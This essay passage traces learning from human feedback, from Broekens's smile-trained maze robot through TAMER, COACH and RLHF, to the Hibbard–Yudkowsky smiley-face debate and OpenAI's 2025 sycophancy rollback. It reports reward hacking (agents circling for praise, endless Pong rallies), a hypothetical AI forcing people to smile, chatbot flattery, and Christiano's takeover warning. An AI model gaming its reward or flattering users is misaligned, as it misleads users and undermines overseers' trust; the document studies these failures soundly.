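Without the limit on its values, Broekens's robot could have had the same problem, because endless smiles would have been worth far more to it than the food. With the limit, smiles can be worth as much as the food, but not more. Suppose an idealised robot can stand still and is one step from a position worth 10, so moving there is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. If it stands still and gets a smile, the usual formula gives 2 + 0.99 × 9.9, or about 11.8. The limit reduces this to 9.9, the same as the value of moving. Since the robot chose partly at random, it would still reach the food eventually, but it would have no reason to get there sooner.

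Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a more promising state, but pays when it goes back. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the extra rewards add up to

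γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the middle state cancels out, and the same happens on longer paths. If the goal has a potential of 0, the extra rewards on every route to it add up to −Φ(s₀). Riding in circles forever also yields −Φ(s₀), because discounting shrinks the other term towards zero. The extra rewards therefore lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any other kind of added reward can make the agent behave worse unless the designer knows more about the task.

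A bonus for smiles does not follow this rule. Suppose the feedback cell has a potential of 2 and its surroundings have 0. The reward should then be 1.98 for entering the cell, −2 for leaving it, and −0.02 for each step inside it. The observer would have to smile briefly when the robot arrived and look afraid whenever it left, even if it left in the right direction. A more elaborate potential could rise all the way to the food, but a person who keeps smiling while things go well would still break the rule.

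In settings (a) and (b), the smiles ended after a few trials, so they could not permanently change which route was best. Setting (c) was riskier because the predicted smiles continued for 155 trials with no human to stop them.

### Treating feedback as a judgement

Knox and Stone avoid the problem by not adding up future feedback. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict how a trainer would rate each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This amounts to a discount factor of 0. They argue that the agent does not need to look ahead, because the trainer has already considered the consequences when judging an action.

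TAMER ignores any reward built into the task. It also ignores silence, since a trainer who gives no feedback may not be paying attention. In Broekens's 2007 experiment, a neutral face counted as a reward of 0 and could weaken what the robot had learned from earlier smiles. When an agent acts too fast for people to comment on each action, TAMER spreads the feedback over several recent actions, based on how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each one. Broekens's software did not correct for human reaction time.

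In one test, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. One of the faster conventional methods took about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Human feedback helped most at the beginning of training, as it did in the maze.

Knox and Stone describe TAMER as unique in modelling the trainer's feedback, but Broekens had trained a network to predict a human's feedback two years earlier, in setting (c). He used the prediction as an additional reward, while a TAMER agent uses its predictions directly to choose actions.

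Later, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) tested what happens when an agent does add up future human feedback. Knox and Stone suspected that such an agent would go in circles because people give more praise than criticism. In records from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative feedback, including eight whose agents played Tetris terribly. The other trainer had given equal amounts.

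The researchers took models of 19 trainers' feedback from a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They then trained new agents on the predicted feedback with various discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as possible, and at 0.99, the value Broekens used, 18 did. The five agents they watched at a discount factor of 1 were all going in circles.

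The original trainers had taught short-sighted agents, so their feedback might not have suited far-sighted ones. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train agents in a small maze, each with one of five discount factors. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The results suggest that Broekens's method would be risky without two protections that these agents lacked, the food reward and the limit on values. They do not show that his robot, which had both, was going in circles.

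TAMER has a disadvantage too. Its agent learns what the trainer approves of rather than what the trainer wants to achieve, so it may not know what to do if the usual route is blocked. Broekens's robot could keep learning from the food in that case.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues questioned another assumption, that people always judge the same action in the same way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain squares. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well for two rounds, and then always behaved acceptably in the third. Participants judged whether the dog had improved. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the first step of the third round at 9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably, and −10.8 if it had behaved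 well.

The researchers describe this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value the agent can expect if it behaves as usual. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent almost always takes the worst one, the middle one has an advantage of about 1 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, the middle one has an advantage of about −1 and deserves criticism. The best action's advantage shrinks towards 0 as it becomes a habit, so a trainer can gradually stop praising it.

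The COACH method makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. Without feedback, behaviour stays the same, so a COACH agent would not have unlearned the left turn in the 2007 maze just because the smiles stopped.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. This demonstration had a single expert trainer and was not a controlled comparison. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on inferior behaviour, even when the feedback consists of advantages. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

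### Learning a reward from comparisons

TAMER and COACH need a person to watch the agent learn, which is impractical if the agent needs thousands of hours of practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces the human's work by training a reward model on a limited number of judgements and then letting the agent learn from the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work for video games and simulated robots with many joints.

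People watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they could not compare them. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment in a clip, so that the preferred clips got higher totals. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the basic formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

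P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is 73%. If they are 5 and 2, it is 95%. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit people's choices. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so 103 and 102 also give 73%. The comparisons therefore show which clip is better but not whether either is good, and Christiano and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves. They chose comparisons because they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. Broekens decided in advance that a neutral face was worth 0 and a smile 2.

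The agent practised on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare new clips. With 700 human comparisons per task, it performed nearly as well on the simulated robot tasks as agents that received the real reward. With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some Atari games but could not get past the first level of Qbert. The human results came from one run per task, so they are less reliable than the averages for the other agents.

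Setting (c) of the 2007 experiment resembles this method in outline:

| | Broekens, setting (c) | Christiano and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human signal | Smile, fearful look or neutral face | Choice between two clips |
| What the network predicts | The social reward in a situation | A reward that explains people's choices |
| Reward from the task itself | 10 for food | None |
| When people give feedback | Trials 29 to 45 of 200 | Throughout training, less often over time |
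| Tasks | One maze | Eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games |

In both cases, a network learned from a person and then took over some of the person's work. The biggest difference is that Broekens's robot had a goal, finding food, that did not depend on anyone's opinion, and the predicted reward only helped it get there. In the 2017 experiments, the predicted reward was the agent's only guide to the task, so any mistake in it became part of the goal.

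Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning, which is closer to what Broekens did. As the agents improved, they reached situations that the reward model's training had not covered. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. In setting (c), the robot also changed after the observer left, but the food still rewarded it for finishing.

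The resemblance does not mean that RLHF grew out of the 2007 experiment. Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER and COACH but not Broekens, and the original papers on those two methods do not cite him either. Broekens and the inventors of TAMER and COACH all discuss a common predecessor, Cobot, a chat program that learned from its users.

Learning from facial expressions remained a minor line of research. A decade after the experiment, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) wrote in *Emotion in reinforcement learning agents and robots* that the literature on human emotion as a teaching signal was limited, and that it was still an open question whether emotions would be a viable channel for feedback.

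### Smiles as the goal of a powerful AI

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a much more ambitious use of facial expressions in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them. Hibbard did see some dangers, for example that a machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people.

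Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that the machine might learn the wrong idea of happiness. He asked whether a machine that classed a tiny picture of a smiley face with real smiling faces would fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) added that he had already revised the idea in 2004, so that the machine would keep updating its notion of happiness according to whether people agreed with it.

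Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is not the same as knowing which one people want. The training examples fit many ideas of a smile and may not include the strange cases a powerful machine could create. He argued that even a perfect smile detector would not solve the problem, because the machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

This reply is convincing because Hibbard's point about intelligence shows only that the machine could recognise the difference, not that its reward would depend on it. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a related mistake, that the machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but called it moot.

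Little of this applies directly to the robot in the maze. It could change the observer's face only by moving well or badly, and it could not plan to deceive or manipulate anyone. But its reward was also a proxy. The software used the positions of nine stickers to stand in for the observer's pleasure, so a forced grin counted as much as a sincere one. This was harmless because the observer was cooperating, but a more capable system could exploit the difference between what the software measured and what the observer felt.

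### Systems that learn to win approval

Developers now use RLHF to train chatbots, usually by having people compare answers. This can reward wrong answers that please people. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

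Like Broekens, OpenAI had added people's approval to an existing reward. But Broekens's robot received a reward of 10 for food whether or not anyone smiled, and most conversations have no such fixed measure of success.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He is concerned that developers reward models for scoring well instead of for being useful, and that the models are learning to exploit the scoring. The ChatGPT update is evidence of a much milder problem, which users noticed and OpenAI could reverse.
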